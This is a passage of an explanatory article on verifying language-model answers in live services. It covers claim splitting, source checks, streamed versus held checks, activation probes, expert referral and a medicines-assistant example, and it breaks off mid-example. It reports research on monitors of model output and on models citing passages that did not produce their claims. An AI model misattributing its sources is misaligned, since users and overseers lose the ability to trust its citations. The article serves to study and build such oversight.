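# Checking language model answers in use, with retrieved sources and experts on call

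## What is checked, and by whom

A large language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. Developers try to reduce false statements before anybody uses the model. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that good answers become more likely. Testing before release measures how often the finished model answers a fixed set of questions well. Supervision during operation means checking the answers that real users get, either before they read them or soon enough afterwards to correct a mistake.

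A model that answers 95% of test questions correctly will get roughly one in twenty users' questions wrong, if those questions resemble the test, and nobody can tell from the score which answers will be wrong. Checking a model in use therefore means checking individual answers. This has to be done without the answer key that examiners have, because users ask questions whose answers they don't know. The check needs some standard outside the model, and the two obvious candidates are documents that a program can search and people who know the subject.

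### One question, from the user and back

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure asks a medicines-information assistant whether she can add ibuprofen. The model drafts a few sentences, and a program splits the draft into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false on their own. The draft includes the true claim "Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor" and the false claim "The combination carries no risk for the kidneys." The false claim is a material error, meaning one that could lead the user to a harmful or costly decision. A wrong date for the drug's approval would also be an error, but hardly a material one.

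The source check comes next. It automatically compares the answer's claims with passages retrieved from outside the model, in this case perhaps from official product leaflets, and marks each claim as supported, refuted or unresolved. The names of the verdicts vary. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for reading ancient Chinese documents, uses "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient", and adds "not applicable". A claim can stay unresolved because the search missed the right passage or because no such passage exists. Evidence coverage is the share of claims that a passage in the searched sources could settle. It limits any source check, which can at best mark the remaining claims as unresolved, even those that are false.

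The service must then act on the verdicts. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026), a paper on automated contact centres, gives its system four options: answer, ask the user to clarify, abstain, or hand the question to a person. A referral sends an answer or question to a human expert; many papers call this escalation or deferral. The expert here would be a pharmacist, who confirms or corrects the draft before the reply goes back to the user.

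A held check finishes before the user sees the answer, a streamed check runs while the model is still writing, and a later check follows the answer's release. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool for exploring formal arguments, and the tool includes a small held check. Its server compares every citation with the document collection and every quotation with the passages it supplied to the model. A draft that fails goes back to the model once, and if the second draft also fails, the user gets a short notice instead. This catches invented quotations but does not establish that a genuine quotation proves the claim it is cited for.

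CataractBot is a WhatsApp assistant for people awaiting or recovering from cataract surgery. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of its use by 318 patients and attendants at an eye hospital in Bangalore. The bot drew its answers from the hospital's own knowledge base, replied in about nine seconds on average, and marked each reply as unverified by an expert. The question and answer then went to the operating doctor, or to a patient coordinator if the question was about scheduling or insurance. That person stated whether the answer was accurate and complete. After a "No", the patient got a message to wait, the expert typed a correction, and the bot merged it into a new answer. If the first expert did not respond within three hours, the question went to a second one.

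The experts approved about three quarters of the 1,797 answers in the analysis and marked 17.75% "No". Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know", so the rejection rate overstates how often the bot was wrong. In the terms above, CataractBot referred every substantive answer to a doctor without a source check first, and the doctor's verdict was a later check. Verification took 160 minutes on average, and during that time the patient had an answer that nobody had confirmed. *CataractBot* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, describes cataract surgery as a low-stakes setting for a pilot, because the operation is short, straightforward and usually successful. The same delay would be harder to defend for a question about a dangerous combination of drugs.

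### Retrieval for writing and retrieval for checking

CataractBot searched documents to write its answers, not to check them. This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* describes it in two phases. First, a program fetches snippets relevant to the user's question. Then the model writes an answer with those snippets added to its input. The page compares this to an open-book exam. The answer can include links to the sources.

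An answer written from retrieved sources still needs checking. The search takes place before the answer exists, so it can look for text relevant to the question but not for text that bears on each claim. The model may then misread a passage or fill a gap from its training, and no step in the process tests the result. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that medical answers written this way can still contradict established knowledge, and argues for testing each claim afterwards. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user and her purpose. A displayed citation often shows only that the source exists. The article cites SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers in which valid links did not guarantee full support,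 even for models with retrieval.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to produce it. A model can state from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it affected up to 57% of citations.

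Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on small open models with a stricter control. A model answered from five retrieved passages and cited one per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of a sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, left the genuine source in place, and ran the model again. Asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, the model still answered Heath Ledger, but its citation moved from the article about him to the plot summary of a cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, it moved for about 3%. Three further models, trained by rewarding correct final answers, did no better overall. The models have 7 billion parameters, and the rates may not carry over to much larger ones.

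A post-rationalised citation can still be correct, and the user with the blood-pressure tablets has little interest in how the model arrived at a true sentence. A source check that runs after the draft also finds its passages after the fact, which Wallat and colleagues would class as unfaithful by design, but this is not a defect in a check. The check can start its search from the claim, look for passages that contradict it, and consult sources that the writing model never saw. The experiments do show that the model's own citations cannot be accepted as proof. A check that just rereads the passages used for writing is only slightly better, because any errors or gaps in those passages carry over to the check.

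### Earlier work on helping people judge answers

The first prominent systems of this kind gathered evidence and left human readers to judge the answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations, so that raters could judge the accuracy of its answers without doing their own research. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time. These figures measure preference rather than accuracy. *WebGPT* warns that citations make an answer look authoritative and so invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It also notes that the training method rewarded references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly.

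DeepMind made its GopherCite model quote its sources word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), human raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined the third or so of questions on which its answers scored worst, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. On a different test set, built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. An answer counts as supported if the quoted text backs it, but that text may be an advertisement, a satire or mistaken.

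Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked whether non-specialists helped by an unreliable model can do what specialists can. They started from a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, who only judge the result at the end. Their experiment simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants chatted with a model and answered 100 questions, either from specialised exams or about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

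| Percentage correct, from Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Long story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Specialists (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model's help improved laypeople's performance but did not bring them to the level of specialists. The study was also small, with four participants per task after the researchers excluded one from each group who, unaided, did better than the model. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which does not happen in actual use. Some accepted false claims because they sounded plausible, and on the exam questions where the group's vote was most confident, at 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Later evidence counts against even the finding that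 the model helped.

### What sources can settle and what experts can judge

This suggests a division of labour, though it has yet to be shown to work. Searching sources is cheap and takes seconds, but it can settle only what somebody has written down. A fact may follow from the written record without being stated anywhere in it. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a quotation could support only by listing every president's occupation. Other knowledge is never written down. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a study of customer support, examines 22 cases in which the retrieved snippets were insufficient. Typically they lacked a step that experienced staff knew but no article contained, such as an internal cross-check or the right person to contact. This is the researchers' informal reading of their own failures,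 but if it is right, a better search engine would not have helped.

CataractBot's "I don't know" replies show two kinds of gap that need different remedies. Of these replies, 37.5% were to questions on topics missing from the knowledge base, such as yoga postures after surgery, and the hospital could fill those gaps by adding text. Another 29% were to questions about the individual patient, such as the blood-sugar level she should maintain before her operation, which a general document would not contain.

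An expert can look at the patient's record, notice that a question is ambiguous and ask the patient what she meant. But checking takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, models answered within seconds, while people needed between 10 and 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the answers. Reading a chatbot's reply is easier work, so these times suggest an upper limit at most. Experts also disagree. One CataractBot doctor approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, another changed it to two weeks, and both versions ended up in the knowledge base.

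Theoretical work tends to assume that this last difficulty doesn't exist. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap verifier scores each answer in a stream. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a costly "oracle" that is right by definition. This structure suits a medicines service well enough, except that the pharmacist who checks the uncertain answers can be wrong.

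### The example service

The following figures for the invented assistant are all assumptions. It gives 1,000 answers a day with 8 claims each, or 8,000 claims, and 50 of the answers contain a material error. If each of those 50 answers contained a single wrong claim, a source check would have to catch one wrong claim in every 160.

Suppose further that a check flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 others, which for simplicity count as correct. Its catch rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers that it flags, here 80%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 10%. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. A pharmacist who received every flagged answer would therefore find nothing materially wrong in about seven out of ten. Precision is low because correct answers outnumber wrong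 ones by nineteen to one, not because the check is especially bad. If 200 of the 1,000 daily answers were wrong and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would be 67%. All three measures also apply to single claims.

Published rates don't fit this scheme directly. Hajihashemi and Shen's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without asking the expert, which would be 20% here if a referral counts as a flag. Their false-reject rate counts only correct answers that the system rejects outright. It leaves out correct answers referred to the expert, although these also take up the pharmacist's time, so a system can have a low false-reject rate and still refer a large number of correct answers to its experts.

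The pharmacist would find the false alarms by reviewing the 135 flagged answers. The ten wrong answers the check missed would go unnoticed unless someone also reviewed answers that passed. For this reason, Hajihashemi and Shen's algorithm queries the oracle on a small random share of the answers it accepts.

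## Choosing when the check runs

The check assumed for the example service flags 40 of the day's 50 materially wrong answers. If a flag comes before the user reads the answer, it can prevent any harm the answer would have done, but if it comes an hour later, it can prevent only the actions she hasn't yet taken.

### What each timing can still prevent

With a held check, users never read a sentence that the check has flagged. A streamed check can either hold each sentence in a buffer, hidden from the user, until it passes, or let the text appear immediately and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

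*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer until it passes the check. Its checker looks for harmful content rather than factual errors, but the timing works the same way. If the fourth sentence fails, the user may already have read the first three, but she never sees the fourth. Without a buffer, she would see at least part of it. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared three detectors of unsafe text, set to flag at most 5% of safe responses. The flag typically came five to seven tokens (words or parts of words) after the unsafe passage began. Five tokens are about enough for "no risk for the kidneys", and a check that has to search for sources takes longer.

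A check that runs after the user has read the answer can still stop her from continuing to act on it. If she has taken one ibuprofen tablet on the assistant's advice, a correction the same afternoon may prevent a two-week course. The check can also protect later users if the service corrects the document or stored answer that caused the mistake.

### Eight claims in six seconds

Suppose a model takes 6 seconds to write an answer of eight sentences, each making one claim, and finishes a claim every 0.75 seconds. Finding sources for a claim and judging it takes 2 seconds. These figures are invented.

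| Arrangement | First sentence shown | Last sentence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Held, claims checked one after another | 22 s | 22 s |
| Held, all claims checked in parallel | 8 s | 8 s |
| Streamed with a buffer, checks in parallel | 2.75 s | 8 s |
| Streamed with a buffer, one checker | 2.75 s | 16.75 s |
| Later check | 0.75 s | 6 s |

Running eight checks one after another adds 16 seconds to the 6 spent writing, while running them all at once adds 2. Streaming also takes 8 seconds in total, because the model finishes its last claim at 6 seconds and that claim still needs a 2-second check, but the user can start reading after 2.75 seconds instead of 8. The service must run up to three checks at once to stream this way, because new claims arrive faster than one checker can handle them.

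The checker that Yu and colleagues built takes 36 milliseconds per call. In their simulation, with answers of 16 short pieces, pausing the writing model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only 36 milliseconds for most writing speeds, because the model took longer to write a piece than the checker took to judge it. But that checker doesn't search. A source check that takes 2 seconds won't finish in the 0.75 seconds the model takes to write the next sentence, so factual checks need several checkers running in parallel to get the same benefit.

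If the passages are already at hand, checking against them can be quick. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reads the retrieved documents together with the answer and marks unsupported words. Taking inputs one at a time, it processed 62 short ones per second, or 15 per second when each had 24,000 tokens. In a test on long documents, with errors planted in half the answers, a version limited to 8,000 tokens had to cut off part of the input in 95% of cases. Its catch rate was 6%, against 55% for the version that read everything. A service that shortens the input to meet a time limit may therefore still delay the answer but miss most of the errors a full check would catch.

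### Repairing an answer while the model writes it

A language model continues its own text, so it also builds on its own mistakes. Once it has written that a drug combination carries no risk for the kidneys, it is more likely to continue with advice on the dose than with a warning. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with the term "hallucination snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model makes a false statement early on and then fluently justifies it, although it could identify the same statement as false in isolation.

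Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, propose a method called Streaming-VR that intervenes at each sentence:

1. The writing model produces a sentence.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads it together with the sentences before it and returns "true" or "false".
3. A true sentence stays. For a false one, a third model, the refiner, writes a replacement, using the question, any passages the writing model had, and the corrected text so far.
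4. The verifier moves on to the next sentence.

Ko and colleagues trained a small model as the verifier, using true sentences paraphrased from reference answers and false sentences with errors inserted by GPT-4o. The verifier consults no outside source, so their version of Streaming-VR does not check answers against sources, though a source check could replace the verifier.

Ko and colleagues compared the refiner with rewriting the whole answer whenever any sentence failed. The two methods scored almost the same for quality, but the refiner wrote 39.8% fewer tokens on one set of questions and 31.5% fewer on another. They inferred the time saved from these counts because they could not run the models side by side. When the small model Mistral 7B answered without retrieved passages, both methods raised its score for factual correctness from 20.7 to at least 29.4. But when GPT-4o both wrote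 and repaired the answers, the score fell from 34.8 to 29.4, which they attribute to over-correction.

Ko and colleagues also counted "derailed" answers, which are false in every sentence from the first error to the end. These made up 26.3% of the answers with at least one false sentence in one set and 48.9% in the other. The figures don't prove that the first error caused the rest, because a model that knows little about a subject would make a run of errors anyway, and the definition seems to include answers in which only the last sentence is false. The experiment shows that repairing answers sentence by sentence uses fewer resources, but it doesn't test whether an early repair prevents later errors, because the answers were complete before they were split into sentences and the writing model never continued from a repaired one.

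*From Architecture to Output* (2026) comes closer to a test. When the researchers replaced the first error in answers about little-known subjects, later errors fell by half, whether or not the replacement was true. So a good part of the later errors depended on the first one. But half remained, and intervening early can't supply the right answers, which the models rarely knew.

Errors can also become harder to check as the work proceeds. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies four-stage chains of models in which each model passes its work to the next. Checking between stages left 42.2 percentage points fewer errors than using the same tools only at the end. The first check alone caught 75.4%, while the errors were still bare numbers that a program could compare with reference values. By the last stage, they had become part of a written conclusion. A chat service seldom has such reference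 values, so it would probably gain less. Some errors also start late. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces errors in systems that research a question over many steps. In the Google and OpenAI systems, over 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the early stage, while an open-source system made more than 40% of its errors late.

The timing example shows how much time early detection saves if the rest of the answer must be discarded. Suppose the fourth claim is false. The model finishes writing it at 3 seconds, and the streamed verdict arrives at 5, while the model is writing the seventh claim. If the service discards everything from the fourth sentence onwards and restarts there, the last sentence clears its check at 10.75 seconds. With parallel checks at the end, the verdict on the fourth claim arrives at 8 seconds and the last sentence clears its check at 13.75.

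### Spotting invented names from inside the model

Another check uses fewer resources and can run while the model writes. To choose each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented entities, such as names, dates and citations.

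To make training data, the researchers had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as invented. The simplest probe takes the activations from a layer near the end of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. Each entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model. These can change what the model writes, so training has to penalise such changes.

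On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the stronger probe reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90 and the simple one 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, reached 0.71. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

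A service must pick one threshold, and detection at that threshold is less impressive than an AUC of 0.90 suggests. At a 10% false alarm rate, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented entities, and 71% on medical questions from a set it had not trained on. The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors the labelling method found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

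Obeso and colleagues point out a more basic limit. Many errors state a false relation between real things. The false claim in the blood-pressure answer contains no invented entity, since lisinopril, ibuprofen and kidneys all exist, so the probe may well miss it.

A probe consults no source, so a high score is not evidence that a claim is false, and the probe is best used to trigger a source check. Suppose the example service has one wrong claim in each of its 50 wrong answers, and that a probe flags 70% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. It would flag 35 wrong claims and 795 correct ones, so the service would run 830 source checks a day instead of 8,000, and 15 wrong claims would go unchecked. The service could instead check every claim, starting with the flagged ones. Those 15 would then be checked too, but the service would still run all 8,000 checks.

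Letting the probe stop the answer by itself has a bigger drawback. Obeso and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored too high. Without the probe, Llama answered about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were correct. A stricter threshold raised the share of correct answers among those given, but any setting that meaningfully reduced errors also removed about half of the correct answers.

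Many services can't attach a probe. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) notes that companies offering proprietary models over the internet do not expose the activations, and that methods based on repeated sampling multiply the computation needed by 5 to 20. These services can instead pass the text through an open model and probe that model. Obeso and colleagues found that the AUC usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe judged another model's text, although all probes did worse on text from larger models. Running a second model also adds time. In tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, a separate checking model as large as the model writing the text added 84% to 89% to the time per token, while a probe added less than 2%. The separate model caught 84.7% of unsafe responses and the probe caught 71.8%.

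### How much of the answer a detector needs

If a probe responds to whether the model knows its subject, it may work before the model answers. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on activations from the middle layers of small models. One version uses only the question, and the other also uses the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC on four sets of questions was between 0.82 and 0.87 with the question alone and between 0.87 and 0.94 with both. In a further test, using the whole answer instead of its first 5% raised the AUC by 0.049.

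Waiting for the full answer therefore brings a real but fairly small gain, and a service could send a risky question to a stronger model or to a search before the first sentence appears. *DRIFT* also reports how accuracy improves when the system declines the riskiest questions. I would not plan around those figures, because they start from an accuracy of 85.7%, while a table in the same paper gives 56.7% for the same model and question set.

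The detector picks up missing knowledge, but the researchers say it can't detect mistakes in reasoning or errors that the model learned from false training data, and giving it more text won't change that. Unlike checks on uncertainty, checks on content can't find a problem until the model has written it. On one of the test sets that Yu and colleagues used, their checker had flagged 54.6% of harmful responses by the end of the first sentence and 89.8% by the end of the second, largely because the harmful part often didn't appear until the second sentence. Similarly, a service can guess from the question that the answer may be wrong, but it can't check a claim against sources before the model has made it.

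### Covering a whole conversation

Some answers pass a check and later turn out to be wrong. For example, the user might say her kidneys are healthy, get advice on that basis, and remember five messages later that her doctor found reduced kidney function. The leaflet hasn't changed, and a check of only her latest question would not cover the earlier advice.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a map of the conversation. A language model translates each message into one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact or proposing, undermining or revising a hypothesis. An ordinary program then updates the map, which records what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. To check a new answer, the program follows the links backwards and passes the answer only if everything it rests on still stands. When the user withdraws a statement, the program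 follows the links forwards and flags everything that depended on it. Here it would flag the conclusion that ibuprofen is acceptable, and then the advice on the dose.

He and colleagues tested this on long lists in which later entries replaced over a third of the facts. Five models got 94% to 98% of simple questions right when they answered from the map, and 46% to 95% when they retrieved passages from the conversation. On questions that required several linked facts, they got 64% to 74% right with the map and 4% to 13% with retrieval. The test supplied the updates for these maps in structured form, but in a smaller comparison the results barely changed when GPT-4o had to extract the updates from the text. The map's advantage was much smaller in long, open-ended conversations. When the user had revised a premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When nothing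 had changed, the map made no significant difference.

Finding the dependants of a withdrawn statement takes less than a millionth of a second. Building the map takes far more computation, and GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to process a list of 6,000. Models can also make mistakes when building it. On a scripted conversation between engineers, the best model scored 0.91 out of 1 at reading the operations, and the weakest scored 0.59. The method checks only whether an answer fits what the conversation has established. If the user is mistaken about her kidneys, advice based on her mistake still passes, so the map can supplement a source check but can't replace it.

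### How each choice fails

Holding every answer until it has been checked delays all users. In the example service, 950 users a day would wait 8 seconds for an answer that had no material error. The wait is far longer if a person must do the check, as in a system that withholds medical advice until a doctor approves it. The service also has to decide what to do when a search hangs. If it releases the answer after a time limit, the user receives it before the check is finished and isn't told, but if it keeps withholding the answer, she gets nothing.

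Streamed checks judge text before its context is complete. A check may reject "You can take ibuprofen with lisinopril" even though the next sentence would make it acceptable by limiting it to people whose doctor has agreed. It is more dangerous when the first sentence passes and the check then stops the answer at a badly worded warning, because the user has already read the permission but never sees the condition. A sentence-by-sentence check also can't detect a missing warning, because no sentence is false. Only a check of the finished answer can find an omission, and by then the user has read most of it.

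If the check runs after the user has seen the answer, she may have closed the conversation before the correction arrives, or passed the advice on to someone who will never see the correction. She may also have acted on the advice. If she took tablets on that advice at breakfast, a correction at eleven needs to explain what to do now that she has taken them, which is a different answer from the one that was checked against the sources.

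## Checking an answer against retrieved sources

Most current designs for source checks follow two methods from 2024. Wei and colleagues published SAFE first. Later that year, Song, Kim and Iyyer presented VeriScore in *VERISCORE*, keeping SAFE's outline but changing several steps. Researchers built both methods to score language models and still use them that way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in a score, which averages over many answers, but not in a service that has to act on each verdict.

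The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Drop whatever no source could confirm or refute.
4. Choose the sources.
5. Write a query and retrieve passages.
6. Compare the claim with the passages and reach a verdict.
7. Release, repair, withhold or refer the answer.

### From sentences to claims

If a sentence lists two side effects and one is wrong, a single verdict on the sentence can't show which. Splitting the sentence into separate claims solves this, but each extra claim needs its own verdict and often its own search, and some aren't worth checking. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number". Splitting can also lose the connection between facts, which may be the point of the sentence. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying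 that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Sources can confirm both the win and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of splitting text into claims on six test settings, ranging from single sentences to whole answers. Its measure, macro-F1, combines precision and catch rate separately for supported and unsupported items, then averages the two results so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. The paper's own method produced about 8 claims per input and scored 71.75 out of 100. Methods that produced far more or far fewer claims did worse. FActScore, an older method that extracts everything, produced about 23 and scored 65.51. A method that produced fewer than 2 scored 65.91, and on long chatbot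 answers it recognised only 8% of the unsupported items. The number of claims doesn't fully explain these differences, because VeriScore also produced about 8 and scored 69.76, and the method with the fewest claims used a different checking model.

A service can also check simple sentences whole and break up only the complex ones. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to list the pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as a drug and its effect. These pairs form the links of a network. If the network falls into separate pieces, or any two items are more than three links apart, the program checks the connections one by one. Otherwise it checks the sentence as a whole.

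Each claim must then make sense alone. "It can harm the kidneys" is useless as a search query until the program replaces "it" with "taking ibuprofen with lisinopril". SAFE uses a separate model call for this. VeriScore does it during extraction, by showing the model the user's question, up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. When three people compared the two methods' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But Song and colleagues had asked them to favour lists with little uncheckable content and had left out the SAFE step that removes irrelevant claims, so the comparison is biased towards VeriScore. Magomere and colleagues usefully let the model report that it can't make a sentence self-contained instead of guessing. For a medicine, the missing context is often a condition on when the claim holds. For example, a dose may be right for adults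 but wrong for children, so the rewritten claim must include the age group.

The third step needs more care in a medicines service than in the research it comes from. VeriScore drops opinions, hypotheticals, advice and instructions. This removes padding from an answer about history, but in an answer about ibuprofen it removes "You can take it with your blood-pressure tablets", the sentence the user is most likely to act on. The service should instead convert the advice into the factual claim it depends on, here that the combination is suitable for someone like her, and check that claim. It should also record every sentence it drops, because those sentences remain unchecked even if all the other claims pass.

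### Where to search, and for what

A service can search a closed collection, such as the official leaflets for every medicine it covers, or the open web. With a closed collection, the service's operators know who wrote each passage and which version is current. The web covers more questions, but a page that repeats a common mistake can appear to support a false claim.

*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with a search of Wikipedia had little effect on SAFE's results. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. This is weak evidence for a medicines service, because the questions covered general topics that suit an encyclopedia. The correlation was also lower for unsupported claims, which a safety check most needs to find, and two versions can count the same number of them without agreeing on which they are. A medicines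 service could sensibly search the leaflets first and treat a web page as a lead for a pharmacist to follow up, never as grounds for approving a dose that the leaflet doesn't give.

VeriScore uses the claim itself as its query and reads up to ten results. SAFE has a model write up to five queries for each claim. More searching doesn't always help. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which SAFE's searches returned repetitive, misleading snippets, and SAFE rated as true a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A method that ran one search and read the top five results closely judged the claim correctly. It also agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did in the paper's tests.

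A query copied from a false claim tends to find pages that make the same mistake. "Lisinopril starting dose adults" is a better query than "the starting dose of lisinopril is 20 mg" because it doesn't favor passages containing the wrong number. The program should also retrieve enough text to show the conditions attached to a statement. Search snippets often cut off these conditions, but a service with its own document collection can retrieve the whole section of a leaflet.

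### Reaching a verdict

An ordinary program can compare doses, dates and identifiers with those in the source. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that does this for assessors writing damage reports on medical devices. The program accepts 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flags an identifier that differs from the source. For free text, it converts sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close their meanings are. Sigloch and Benzmüller report that the system detected over 83% of the invented structured items and 72% of the invented statements in free text. The program compares structured values exactly, so the misses there probably come from the earlier steps of finding each value in both texts and pairing the right ones.

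A dose check should convert the doses in the answer and the source to the same unit, so that 0.5 g matches 500 mg, and then compare the number, frequency, patient group and purpose separately. Measuring the similarity of the text would be a poor check, because "Start with 10 mg once a day" and "Start with 20 mg once a day" have nearly the same wording but give different doses.

Other claims need a model to judge them. An entailment model is a fairly small model trained only to decide whether a passage supports a statement. It is fast and takes little compute. Magomere and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters throughout their main tests. A large general model can follow more complicated instructions and combine several passages, but it takes more compute and may rely on its training instead of the passage. Small models can be good enough, since an 8-billion-parameter model that Song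 and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's verdicts reached an F1 of 0.841 against human verdicts.

VeriScore's rules for combining evidence work for either kind of judge. A claim is supported only if the passages support every part of it and contradict none. It is refuted if they contradict at least one part. It stays unresolved if some part has no evidence for or against it, or if the passages disagree with each other.

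### Why unresolved must not count as supported

Song and colleagues had three people apply these rules to 320 claims from model answers, using the search results for each claim. They marked 176 as supported, 9 as refuted and 135, or 42%, as unresolved. Some unresolved claims were too vague to check, but for many, part of the claim or the connection between its parts was missing from the search results. One unconfirmed claim in a later sample was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but the two never appeared together in the search results.

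This is typical of invented facts. People record the year a drug was approved, but nobody lists the years in which it wasn't. A check is therefore more likely to find no evidence about a false claim than to find evidence against it. A service that counted unresolved claims as supported could have flagged at most 9 of these 320 claims. Neither Song and colleagues nor the service could establish how many of the other 135 were false.

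They then merged refuted and unresolved claims into one class, "unsupported", partly because refutations were rare. Models also did worse when asked for a three-way verdict. Merging is safe when the only decision is whether to release a claim. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because a refuted claim, unlike an unresolved one, usually comes with a passage that can correct it. A service could first check whether the passages support the claim and, only if they don't, check whether they contradict it.

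Referring every answer with an unresolved claim can create a lot of work for experts. If 42% of the example service's claims stayed unresolved, independently of each other, about 99% of its eight-claim answers would contain at least one unresolved claim. At 5%, the share would still be 34%. The 42% comes from web searches on mixed subjects, and a good collection of leaflets should do much better on questions about medicines. But with poor evidence coverage, a service must either refer nearly every answer or release claims that it hasn't checked.

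### From verdicts to a decision

The service can send an answer if all its claims pass. If a claim fails, the service must first identify the cause. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to distinguish two kinds of error in answers written from retrieved text. In a retrieval error, the search returned passages that don't bear on the question, so the service needs to search again. In a grounding error, the passages are relevant but the answer doesn't reflect them, so the service needs to generate a new answer. Rewriting an answer from irrelevant passages would waste a model call and might produce another unsupported statement.

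The same distinction helps with single claims. Wang and colleagues search again only for the unresolved parts of a complicated sentence. They group these parts, rewrite each group as a fuller claim with its context restored, and run a new search on that claim. The sentence fails if any part is refuted and passes only if every part is supported.

After repairing a sentence, the service must check the new version too, because rewriting can make a strong model's answers worse, as the tests of sentence-by-sentence repair showed. The service also needs a limit on repair attempts, after which it can withhold the answer or refer it to a pharmacist.

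### One answer, from draft to decision

Suppose a user asks what dose of lisinopril people start on and whether she can take ibuprofen with it for a few days. The service searches an official label. To keep the example short, simplified wording stands in for the label's own text, and nobody should take a dose from it:

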